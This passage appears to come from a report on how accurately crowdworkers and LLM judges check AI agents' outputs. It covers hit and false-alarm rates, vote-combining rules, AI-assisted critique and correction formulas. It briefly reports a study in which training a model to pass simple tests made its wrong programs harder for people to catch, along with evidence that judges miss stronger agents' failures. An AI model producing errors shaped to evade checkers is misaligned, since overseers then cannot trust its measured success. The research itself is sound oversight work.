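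A 2026 comparison of 13 survey companies found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of them contained text that a person had probably not written, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* On Mechanical Turk, the thirteenth, the share was about 16% of 400 responses. Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, paid for the study and built the detector. The lead author and one other author work for Prolific, and a third used to advise it. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could complete online surveys undetected, objected that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not given them access to the detector.

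The detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by people. But a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would still have about a 29% chance of clearing all 124 people, so some of the few flagged responses from the 12 companies may have been human. The lead author thinks most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts, because they were inconsistent and showed little understanding, whereas the chatbots the team tested did better than people on nearly all measures. An attention check will therefore catch a crude script but not a good chatbot. The study also looked mainly for surveys completed by software, so it offers less reassurance about people who ask a chatbot for help with individual questions.

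All these methods look for signs in written answers or in how people enter them, but a pass or fail verdict contains no text to analyse. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a method for such verdicts. The developer gets a language model's verdict on each output and separates the outputs the model passed from those it failed. Within each group, the method measures how often a worker agrees with another worker about the same output, and subtracts how often their verdicts match on different outputs.

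Suppose the model passed 100 outputs, and two honest workers each flagged the same 15. Their verdicts on the same output always match. Their verdicts on two different, randomly chosen outputs match about 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Their score is the difference, 25.5 points. A worker who copies the model passes all 100 outputs. These verdicts match an honest worker's 85% of the time, whether they concern the same output or different ones, so the score is zero.

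The method worked well on real sets of labels to which the researchers had added simulated cheats. But it depends on honest workers noticing things the model misses. Otherwise, they also score about zero, and the developer cannot tell them from the workers who copied.

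## Several checkers and help from AI

Most developers show each output to three or five workers and take the majority verdict, expecting individual mistakes to cancel out. This works only if each worker catches more than half of the errors and the workers tend to miss different ones.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose three workers check an output independently, and each flags it with probability p. The probability that at least two of them flag it is

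3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If three workers each flag an output independently with probability p, the probability that at least one flags it is 1 − (1 − p)³, and the probability that all three do is p³. Here p is the hit rate H if the output is faulty and the false-alarm rate F if it is sound. The table assumes H = 0.6, F = 0.1 and a batch of 40 outputs, 10 of which are faulty.

| Rule for failing an output | H | F | Precision | Accuracy |
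|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker's verdict | 0.60 | 0.10 | 67% | 82.5% |
| All three flag it | 0.22 | 0.001 | 99% | 80% |
| At least two flag it | 0.65 | 0.03 | 89% | 89% |
| At least one flags it | 0.94 | 0.27 | 54% | 78% |

The majority vote removes most of the false alarms but costs three times as much as one worker and catches only slightly more errors. Failing an output if any worker flags it catches nearly every error but also rejects more than a quarter of the correct outputs.

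A majority vote reduces false alarms if each worker flags correct output less than half the time, but it also catches fewer errors than a single worker would if each worker misses most of them. When workers judge independently and each catches 40% of errors, a majority of three catches about 35%, and a majority of five only 32%. For the same reason, Epping and colleagues' students missed more of the rare cancerous cells when their verdicts were pooled.

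Requiring fewer flags to fail an output can solve this problem. If five workers each have H = 0.4 and F = 0.1, failing every output that at least two of them flag gives H ≈ 0.66 and F ≈ 0.08, which is better than one worker on both measures. A developer therefore has to measure the workers' hit rate, for example with seeded errors, before choosing a rule.

The developer can also get a majority verdict from three workers without paying for three checks of every output, because the third verdict matters only when the first two differ. With the workers in the table, the first two differ on 48% of faulty outputs and 18% of sound ones, so about 90 checks of the 40 outputs give the same verdicts as 120.

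### Shared blind spots

These formulas assume that every error is equally hard to notice. In practice, some errors escape nearly everyone, and adding workers does little to catch them.

The workers in Beck and colleagues' study, for example, caught 82% of simple slips but only 31% of errors that required applying definitions. If a batch contained equal numbers of both, one worker would catch 56.5% of the errors on average. A majority vote of three would catch 91% of the slips and 23% of the harder errors, or 57% overall, which is almost no better than one worker. Rejecting every figure that at least one of the three flagged would catch 83% of the errors, compared with 92% if all the errors were equally hard.

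Workers can also raise false alarms for the same reason, as those with the longer hotel descriptions may have done. A majority vote will then confirm their mistake.

Workers who see different evidence should be less likely to make the same mistakes. One worker could compare the agent's email with the request, while another checks the website after the agent has finished. The developer would then have to fail the output if either worker found an error, because each can see errors that the other cannot.

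### Reviewing the flagged outputs

A second stage of review can keep most of the hits from a lenient rule while removing nearly all of its false alarms. In the batch of 40, at least one of the three workers would flag about 17 outputs, 9 of them faulty. If a specialist re-examines these 17 and confirms 90% of the real errors and 5% of the false alarms, the final hit rate is 0.94 × 0.9 ≈ 0.84 and the false-alarm rate is 0.27 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01.

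This works because the specialist is better at the task than the workers. If another crowdworker with H = 0.6 and F = 0.1 did the review, the final rates would be 0.56 and 0.03, which is worse than a simple majority vote. The reviewer also can't catch an error that all three workers missed, because that output never reaches the reviewer.

Review is less efficient when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 outputs were faulty, the three workers would flag about 284, of which only 19 would be faulty. The specialist would spend most of their time dismissing false alarms, and might begin to miss real errors because they saw so few.

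### Crowds compared with LLM judges

Researchers have often compared crowdworkers with LLM judges by measuring how well each agrees with other people. Three recent comparisons used single responses or political texts, not the work of agents.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, the checkers deducted points from a chatbot's response for listed faults, such as giving a student the full solution when the student had asked only for guidance. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.583 between OpenAI's model o3 and the average score of the Prolific workers, compared with 0.320 between one worker and the average of the others. The researchers also read some of the responses on which o3 and the workers disagreed, and tended to agree with o3.

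The comparison favours the model, because one worker's score contains a lot of random error that an average cancels out. An agreement of 0.32 between one worker and the average of about four others implies that two individual workers agree at only about r = 0.2. The averages of two separate groups of k workers would then agree at about

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

which is 0.56 for groups of five. This treats alpha as a correlation, so it is only approximate. But it suggests that o3 matched the workers' average about as well as a second group of five workers would have done. That is impressive for one model, but it doesn't show that o3 was more accurate than a group of workers.

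*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used yes-or-no questions based on 14 political science studies, such as whether a passage presents climate change as a security threat. The three authors, who are doctoral students, and 13 language models classified 100 texts for each question. On the platform CloudResearch Connect, 165 workers each classified 20 of the texts for one question. The workers were native English speakers with approval rates of at least 95%, and the survey blocked copying to make it harder to consult a chatbot.

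On those 20 texts, agreement with the authors averaged 0.199 for the workers and 0.329 for the models. The models were closer to the authors on 11 of the 14 questions. Both averages are low partly because half of the texts were the ones on which the models had disagreed most.

For two of the questions, political scientists who specialised in the subject labelled the same 20 texts. The table shows how often their answers matched those of each group.

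| Specialists compared with | Texts on which the models agreed most | Texts on which the models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Each other | 93% | 60% |
| Language models | 90% | 56% |
| Crowdworkers | 68% | 66% |

The models did much better than the workers on the clear texts but worse on the contested ones. Each column covers only 20 texts, so the workers' lead on the contested texts may be due to chance. The way the researchers chose the texts also exaggerates the drop in the models' results, because models that contradict each other cannot all match the specialists.

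Over all 14 questions, the workers disagreed more about texts that the authors or the models also disagreed about. This shows that people and models find the same texts difficult, though they may not make the same mistakes. Part of the difficulty came from vague instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one question, agreement among the authors rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and the workers also disagreed less. Clarifying the instructions may therefore be a cheaper improvement than hiring more workers or using a different judge.

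*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) reported very different results. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents and writes an answer from them. The researchers collected answers from freelancers and from GPT-4o, and 420 Prolific workers compared 1,352 pairs of them. Five workers judged each pair on seven questions, such as which answer was easier to follow or covered more aspects of the topic.

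The workers' agreement averaged only 0.19. The researchers used a statistical method to estimate each worker's competence and removed roughly the quarter with the lowest estimates, which raised agreement to 0.41. But the method had no reference labels and inferred competence from the workers' answers, so some of the rise may come from removing people who disagreed with the rest. On 30 of the pairs that had divided the workers, three of the researchers hardly agreed with each other either (0.03).

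GPT-4o's agreement with the workers' combined verdicts was between 0.00 and 0.16, depending on the question and the prompt. Its verdicts were usually fairly consistent when the researchers reversed the order of the two answers, so random variation does not explain the low agreement. Its verdicts on the seven questions were also much more strongly correlated with one another than the workers' were, which suggests that it mostly chose the answer it preferred overall. A newer model might agree with the workers more.

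Gienapp and colleagues did not ask workers about factual correctness, because checking it would have required comparing the answers with the sources in detail. Their study therefore measures how well workers compare the usefulness of answers, not how well they catch unsupported claims.

### What agreement with a crowd can prove

When a developer wants to know which of two explanations readers find clearer, the average judgment of many readers is close to the right answer by definition. This isn't true of factual questions, such as whether a reservation exists, because most workers can be wrong about them.

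A developer who chooses an LLM judge by how often it agrees with crowdworkers can pick the worse judge. Suppose 10 outputs in a batch of 40 are faulty, and the workers' majority verdict catches 6 of them with no false alarms. A judge that flags the same 6 agrees with the workers on every output but misses 4 faulty ones. A judge that flags all 10 faulty outputs and no others agrees with the workers on only 90% of the batch.

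Agreement is more informative when the developer knows how accurate the crowd is. If the crowd is right on a share a of the outputs and the judge matches it on a share g, the judge's accuracy must lie between

a + g − 1 and 1 − |a − g|

In the example, the crowd is right about 36 of the 40 outputs (a = 0.9). A judge that agrees with the crowd 90% of the time could be anywhere from 80% to 100% accurate. It is 100% accurate if it disagrees only where the crowd is wrong, and 80% accurate if it disagrees only where the crowd is right. If the crowd were right 70% of the time, a judge with the same rate of agreement would be between 60% and 80% accurate.

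### AI critiques and arguments as an aid

AI can also help people check instead of replacing them. In an early experiment, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques pointing out inaccuracies and missing information in summaries. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked unassisted.

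Finding more flaws does not necessarily make a checker more accurate, because a critique can also persuade someone to reject a sound output. *FindTheFlaws* notes that the summaries were fairly simple compared with problems that require specialist knowledge, and that later research has mostly tested whether people reach the right verdict, much less often whether they identify the real flaw.

Two experiments on harder questions found less benefit. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, first recruited 192 Prolific workers with approval rates of at least 97%. Each worker answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a first guess, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. Before the conversation, half of them also read a short argument by the model for each of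 the two answers. The researchers told everyone that the model was usually but not always right, and chose the questions so that its own answer was right on three of the four.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Workers before the conversation | 55% |
| Workers after the conversation, without the two arguments | 69% |
| Workers after the conversation, with the two arguments | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

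The conversation helped, but the workers would have done slightly better by always accepting the model's answer. The arguments made no significant difference overall. Workers who read them were more accurate when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation.

The overall figures don't show how seldom the workers caught the model's errors. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions on which the model's own answer was wrong. If choosing the other answer counts as flagging an error, the hit rate was 37.5%. The overall accuracy implies a false-alarm rate of about 18%, so d′ was about 0.6. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40, the worker drew out contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from them.

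For a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers on Upwork instead of Prolific workers and gave them far more time. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 questions on similar subjects, for $17.50 per question. They made a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

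The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it and 75% for GPT-4 alone. One reason may be the quality of the suggested points, since specialists thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer were also right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, though with so few people this mainly shows how much individuals vary.

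After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a later group who earned $15 per correct answer. The researchers attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what a person already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and a person who confirms some of them may come to trust the conclusion too. Participants wrote down their own guess before seeing GPT-4's answer, but an uninformed guess was evidently not enough to prevent this bias.

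The experiments tested simple forms of help, using old models. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, treats the Prolific experiment as preliminary and cautions that the results reveal little about more elaborate methods, such as debates over several rounds.

They also reanalysed an older experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, longer conversations more often ended in wrong answers. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy stops being useful once the model knows everything the person knows.

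AI help is probably most useful when a worker can verify it quickly. If the AI points out that a hotel booking ends on Sunday when the request specified Monday, the worker can check by comparing the two dates. But a non-lawyer given an argument about the law of evidence can judge little except how convincing it sounds. In *DeepFact*, specialists became much more accurate when they reviewed AI checkers' verdicts and evidence, but they had the knowledge to assess that evidence.

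### Replacing the crowd with models

One argument for using LLM judges instead of crowdworkers is cost. In Gienapp and colleagues' study, a combined verdict from five workers cost about 30 cents, while a verdict from GPT-4o cost less than half a cent. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with the study's three authors about as well as the authors agreed with each other, and concluded that there is little reason to prefer even attentive people on quality alone. Qin and colleagues' Mechanical Turk workers were already less accurate than GPT-4 in 2024, and some workers now paste their tasks into a chatbot anyway.

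The main objection is that someone still has to check whether the judge is right. Gienapp and colleagues cite critics who call it circular to have language models evaluate the output of language models. A judge may miss the same errors as the agent, and several judges may all miss the same ones. All five judges in *CoworkerBench* approved the early offer to the advertiser, so a majority vote would have approved it too.

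Nakamura and colleagues keep people in the process for this reason. They recommend that people label a small random sample first, and that researchers drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other. Human reviewers would then check the texts on which the remaining models disagree. This directs human effort to the difficult cases, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the models make, so people also have to check some outputs that every model judged correct.

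Crowdworkers' verdicts are a poor standard for this test, because a crowd that misses most errors will mark a judge wrong for finding them. A developer needs seeded errors or labels from specialists with enough time and evidence. Measuring a hit rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96/0.1)² ≈ 92 faulty outputs. If one output in ten is faulty, the specialists would have to label about 920 outputs to find that many. The judge can then grade many thousands of outputs, but the developer has to repeat the test after changing the judge or the agent, because a new agent may make errors that the old test did not contain.

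## What checking errors do to an agent's measured success rate

An agent's success rate, when measured as the share of outputs that workers passed, reflects the workers' mistakes as well as the agent's. Missed errors raise the measured rate and false alarms lower it. These effects can cancel out, but only at one particular failure rate, so a checker who measures one agent's success rate accurately will usually mismeasure the next agent's.

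### From true failures to flagged outputs

Let e be the share of an agent's outputs that are really faulty. If workers have a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, the total share they flag is

p = eH + (1 − e)F

and the measured success rate is 1 − p. If several workers vote on each output, H and F are the rates for the vote. The table uses H = 0.6 and F = 0.1.

| True failure rate | Share flagged | True success rate | Measured success rate |
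|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| 10% | 15% | 90% | 85% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| 100% | 60% | 0% | 40% |

If one agent fails 20% of the time and another fails 10% of the time, workers flag 20% and 15% of their outputs, so the measured gap is 5 points instead of 10. The formula can also be written p = F + e(H − F), so the measured gap between any two agents is the true gap multiplied by H − F.

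Misses and false alarms cancel when the agent's true failure rate, e, equals F/(F + 1 − H), where H is the share of failures that checkers catch and F is the share of successes they wrongly flag. That rate is 20% here. An agent that fails less often looks worse than it is, and one that fails more often looks better. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the same pattern for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. A judge with H = 0.7 and F = 0.1 gives the right score only to a model that fails 25% of the time.

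A smaller gap is also harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between failure rates of 20% and 10%, a developer needs about 200 outputs from each agent if the checkers are perfect, and about 900 with these workers.

Real checkers can be worse than the ones in the table. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an LLM judge's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and had a false-alarm rate of 10%, so H − F was 0.34. H − F was about the same for the Mechanical Turk workers who voted on rewrites in the Soylent study. With checkers like these, a true gap of 10 points between two agents would be measured as 3.4 points.

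### When the worse agent gets the better score

So far the agents' ranking has stayed the same because H and F were the same for both. The ranking can change if one agent's errors are easier to see. Suppose F = 0.1 for both agents, but workers catch 80% of the first agent's errors and only 30% of the second's.

| Agent | True failure rate | H | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 + 0.08 = 24% |
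| Second | 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.07 = 16% |

The second agent fails 50% more often than the first, but its measured success rate is 8 percentage points higher. Checking more outputs would only make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

Hit rates this far apart are realistic, since Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers were more than twice as likely to catch a simple slip as an error they could recognize only by applying a definition. A smaller difference can also reverse the ranking. With the failure rates in the table, this happens whenever workers catch less than about 57% of the second agent's errors.

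An agent's style could have the same effect. The human evaluators studied by Oliveira and colleagues relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, all of which can hide factual errors. An agent that starts writing longer reports with more links might therefore score better without making fewer mistakes.

### Whether stronger agents' failures are harder to see

If an agent's visible errors disappear first as it improves, the errors that remain will be harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found this when 15 language models checked answers from 15 others. Wrong answers from weak models were easier to reject because weak models made more obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, than stronger models did.

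*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports the same pattern for agents. The main experiment used 35 configurations of a simple coding agent, which differed in model or settings. Each configuration had tried to solve 250 real problems from open-source software projects, and the projects' tests determined whether each patch worked. Success rates ranged from 20% to 78%. Three LLM judges then saw each problem and patch, but not the test results.

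The judges accepted many patches that failed the tests. For the typical agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each caught about a third of the failures, and GPT-6 Sol caught 60%. GPT-6 Sol's rate ranged from 31% to 98% depending on the agent, though some agents had few failures to judge. When Li compared failed patches for the same problem, the judges accepted those from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The pattern also appeared in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, on the same problems.

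The tests are imperfect, so some of the "failed" patches may have been good. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample, and its verdict contradicted the test result for 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted. This rate was about the same for strong and weak agents, so faulty tests don't seem to explain the pattern. Li also tested whether an agent's closing message makes judges more likely to accept a patch. Adding the message changed each judge's acceptance rate for failed patches by at most 1.5 points on average, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

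If workers catch a smaller share of errors as agents get stronger, the agents seem to improve more than they did. For example, if an agent's failure rate drops from 30% to 20% while the hit rate H drops from 0.8 to 0.3, workers flag 31% of the old version's outputs and 14% of the new one's, so a 10-point improvement looks like 17 points. In 20 comparisons between older and newer versions, Li's judges overstated the improvement by 2.8 points on average.

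False-alarm rates can differ between agents too, and in one case the difference reversed a ranking. In a simulated shop, a check of the final state of the database counted 71% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's conversations as successful and 62% of GPT-4o's. GPT-6 Sol, acting as the judge, scored GPT-4o almost 18 points higher than Claude. The shop's policy forbade an agent to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this constantly, and the judge often cited it when rejecting Claude's successful conversations. The judge arguably applied the policy correctly, but the database check did not cover that rule. Developers therefore have to decide what counts as success before they can say whether a checker was wrong.

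There appears to be no comparable test of crowdworkers. Li planned for two people to review 489 of the patches, but neither had supplied any labels when the paper appeared. In Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, participants, most of them non-experts, checked models' answers to questions about arithmetic, anagrams, geography and science. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognise as hard. The paper breaks these mistakes down by question difficulty but not by model strength.

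The closest evidence from people comes from two studies of single responses. Kamoi and colleagues' experts missed a larger share of the faulty mathematics problems written by GPT-4 than of those written by Llama 2, a weaker model, although the samples were small. In Wen and colleagues' second experiment, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They accepted 30% of the wrong programs a model wrote before the researchers trained it to pass two simple tests per problem, and 48% of those it wrote afterwards. The share of all its programs that the students approved rose by 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. This shows that training can make a model's errors harder for people to detect, but it doesn't show that greater ability has the same effect, because the model had not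 become better at programming.

### Correcting the measured rate

A developer who knows H and F can work backwards from the flagged share to the true failure rate:

e = (p − F)/(H − F)

Lee and colleagues trace this correction, which is also used for medical screening tests, to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. If workers with H = 0.6 and F = 0.1 flag 15% of an agent's outputs, the estimated failure rate is 0.05/0.5 = 10%. The formula cannot be used if H = F, because the verdicts then contain no information. It also gives a negative failure rate if workers happen to flag a smaller share than F.

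The developer has to estimate H, the share of errors that workers catch, and F, the share of correct outputs they wrongly flag, from test outputs whose correct verdicts are known. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If workers catch 24 of 40 seeded errors, the estimate of H is 0.6, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/40) ≈ 0.15, so the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. If workers flag 20% of an agent's outputs and F is 0.1, the uncertainty in H alone means the agent's failure rate could be anywhere from 15% to 29%.

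The uncertainty in F often matters more. Suppose workers check n outputs from the agent, m faulty test outputs and k sound ones. Leaving out a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues add, the 95% interval for e extends on either side by

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + e²H(1 − H)/m + (1 − e)²F(1 − F)/k] / (H − F)

The table applies this to an agent with 15% of its 400 outputs flagged, again with H = 0.6 and F = 0.1.

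| What the developer reports | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged, uncorrected | 15% | ±3.5 points |
| Failure rate, H and F known exactly | 10% | ±7 points |
| Failure rate, 40 seeded errors and 400 sound test outputs | 10% | ±9 points |
| Failure rate, 40 seeded errors and 40 sound test outputs | 10% | ±18 points |

The uncorrected figure has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true rate. In the last row, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate accounts for more than four-fifths of the variance, because nine in ten of this agent's outputs are sound. For an agent that fails half the time, the hit rate would be the main source of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with about ten test items of each kind, then adding more of whichever kind would narrow the interval most.

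Larger tests don't help if the test errors are unlike the agent's own. If workers catch a share H₁ of the test errors but a share H₂ of the real ones, the corrected failure rate will on average be

e × (H₂ − F)/(H₁ − F)

Correcting for workers' checking errors can make the estimate of an agent's failure rate worse if the correction assumes the wrong detection rate. Suppose the correction assumes that workers flag 60% of failed outputs, but they actually flag 40%. It also assumes, correctly, that they flag 10% of successful outputs. If the agent fails 20% of the time, workers flag 16% of its outputs, and the correction lowers that estimate to 12%, further from the true rate.

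The test can also change how workers behave, because people tend to catch more errors when errors are common. If the developer adds 40 outputs with seeded errors to a batch of 100 that contains 10 real failures, 50 of the 140 outputs are faulty. The developer can use the H measured on this larger batch to correct the verdicts on the agent's outputs in it, but not verdicts from an earlier batch without seeded errors.

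Reusing H and F from an agent's previous version is risky for the same reason. When Li corrected each new version's score with the old version's error rates, the average error in the comparison between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and 59 of 60 comparisons got worse. The three judges used had H − F values between about 0.2 and 0.4, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any mistake. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding before the end, and on its incomplete data the correction raised the error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

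*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise advises against using one set of test items for several models by default, and warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better. In the ranking example above, correcting both agents' failure rates with H = 0.6 gives 28% and 12%, which doubles the false gap.

Li's alternative is to sample tasks at random and get reliable verdicts on both versions' outputs for each task. This requires no assumptions about H and F, but it takes many labels. Suppose two versions get different results on 25% of tasks and their success rates differ by five percentage points. The developer would need about 780 labelled tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 610 with help from an LLM judge that is fairly good at telling the versions apart.

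### How faulty labels distort the test of an LLM judge

Developers often measure an LLM judge's H and F against human verdicts. Lee and colleagues' method treats those verdicts as correct, so any mistakes in them carry over into the judge's measured H and F.

Suppose workers with a hit rate of H = 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of F = 0.1 label 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are faulty. They flag 120 of the faulty outputs and 80 of the sound ones. A perfect judge flags only the 200 faulty outputs. It appears to catch 120 of the 200 outputs the workers labelled faulty and to raise false alarms on 80 of the 800 they labelled sound. A developer who trusts these labels would conclude that the judge has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

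If the developer uses these figures to correct the judge's later results, those results become wrong too. When the next agent fails 10% of the time, the perfect judge flags 10% of its outputs, but the "corrected" failure rate is (0.10 − 0.10)/0.5 = 0. For an agent that fails 40% of the time, the corrected rate is (0.40 − 0.10)/0.5 = 0.60, or 60%.

A perfect judge's apparent hit rate always equals the workers' precision, so it also falls as errors become rarer. If only 5% of the outputs were faulty, the same workers would make a perfect judge appear to catch 24% of errors.

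Better-qualified people also make labelling mistakes. According to Li, two experts who labelled the same traces of web agents agreed on 89% of them. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) re-examined the answer keys of well-known tests for language models. On SVAMP, a set of math word problems, about 75% of the models' apparent errors were on questions that were badly written or had the wrong answer in the key. A developer can look for such mistakes by having a specialist re-examine the outputs where the judge and the labels disagree, and a random sample of those where they agree.

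### What published evaluations leave out

Readers can rarely make these corrections because papers seldom include the necessary information. The audits below cover research on text generation in general rather than on agents.

*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) describes a project to repeat published human evaluations. Only 13% of the authors contacted were willing and able to supply what a repeat required. The researchers systematically selected six experiments from recent papers and found at least one flaw in each. The sample is small, and if 60% of all experiments had flaws, six out of six would still occur about 5% of the time.

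Some of the flaws affected the count of errors directly. In one experiment, annotators marked every error in a text, but the analysis code kept only the last one in each sentence. In another, researchers excluded participants whose answers they considered too far from what they expected, without recording a clear rule. One paper reported using 50 items in each of two conditions, when it had used 25. A published script would have shown workers one system's outputs twice and another's never, but its authors said they introduced the mistake when documenting the code after the experiment, so it did not affect the results.

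Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of unsupported or false claims in generated text. Only eight supplied all ten basic details they looked for. Forty-one did not mention quality assurance, 37 did not give the annotators' pay, 34 did not describe the interface, 18 did not provide guidelines, and 11 did not state the number of annotators. Conferences had already tried to fix this with a checklist that asks for the full instructions, but 30% of the papers subject to it still left out the guidelines.

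*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the largest and most recent of the three audits, scored 284 papers on whether they reported 20 details, giving credit for any information at all. The median paper reported seven. Only 6% mentioned filtering out bad data, for example with attention checks, and none had calculated in advance how many outputs it needed. The median evaluation had 170 items. At that size, a measured success rate of 80% is uncertain by six points either way, even if every verdict is right.

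Mei and colleagues also found more papers using people to validate LLM judges, but no obvious improvement in how those papers reported the human work. Their own paper reports its annotators' agreement on yes-or-no questions inconsistently, as 81% in one place and 73% in another.

### What a study should report

None of these audits checks whether papers report hit and false-alarm rates, and without those rates readers cannot tell how far the measured success rate is from the true one. A study that uses people to measure an agent's success should include:

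- who the checkers were, how the researchers recruited, tested and paid them, and how many people checked each output
- the full instructions and a screenshot of the task, showing whether checkers saw the final message, the trace or the outcome
- the rule for excluding workers, written before the data came in, and the result with nobody excluded
- every individual verdict, without workers' identification numbers, and the rule for combining verdicts
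- H and F for each agent, as counts rather than percentages alone, with the source of the test errors and the error prevalence in the batch
- where the reference labels came from, and how many changed when somebody re-examined them
- the failure rate before and after correction, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in H and F

Thomson and colleagues also recommend running a pilot and having a second researcher review the code, which might have caught the bug that dropped errors.

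Most of these details fit into a few sentences. For the agent in the table of margins, the main ones would be that workers flagged 60 of 400 outputs, caught 24 of 40 seeded errors, and wrongly flagged 40 of 400 outputs that specialists had found sound. The measured success rate is 85%, and the corrected rate is 90% (95% interval, 81% to 99%).
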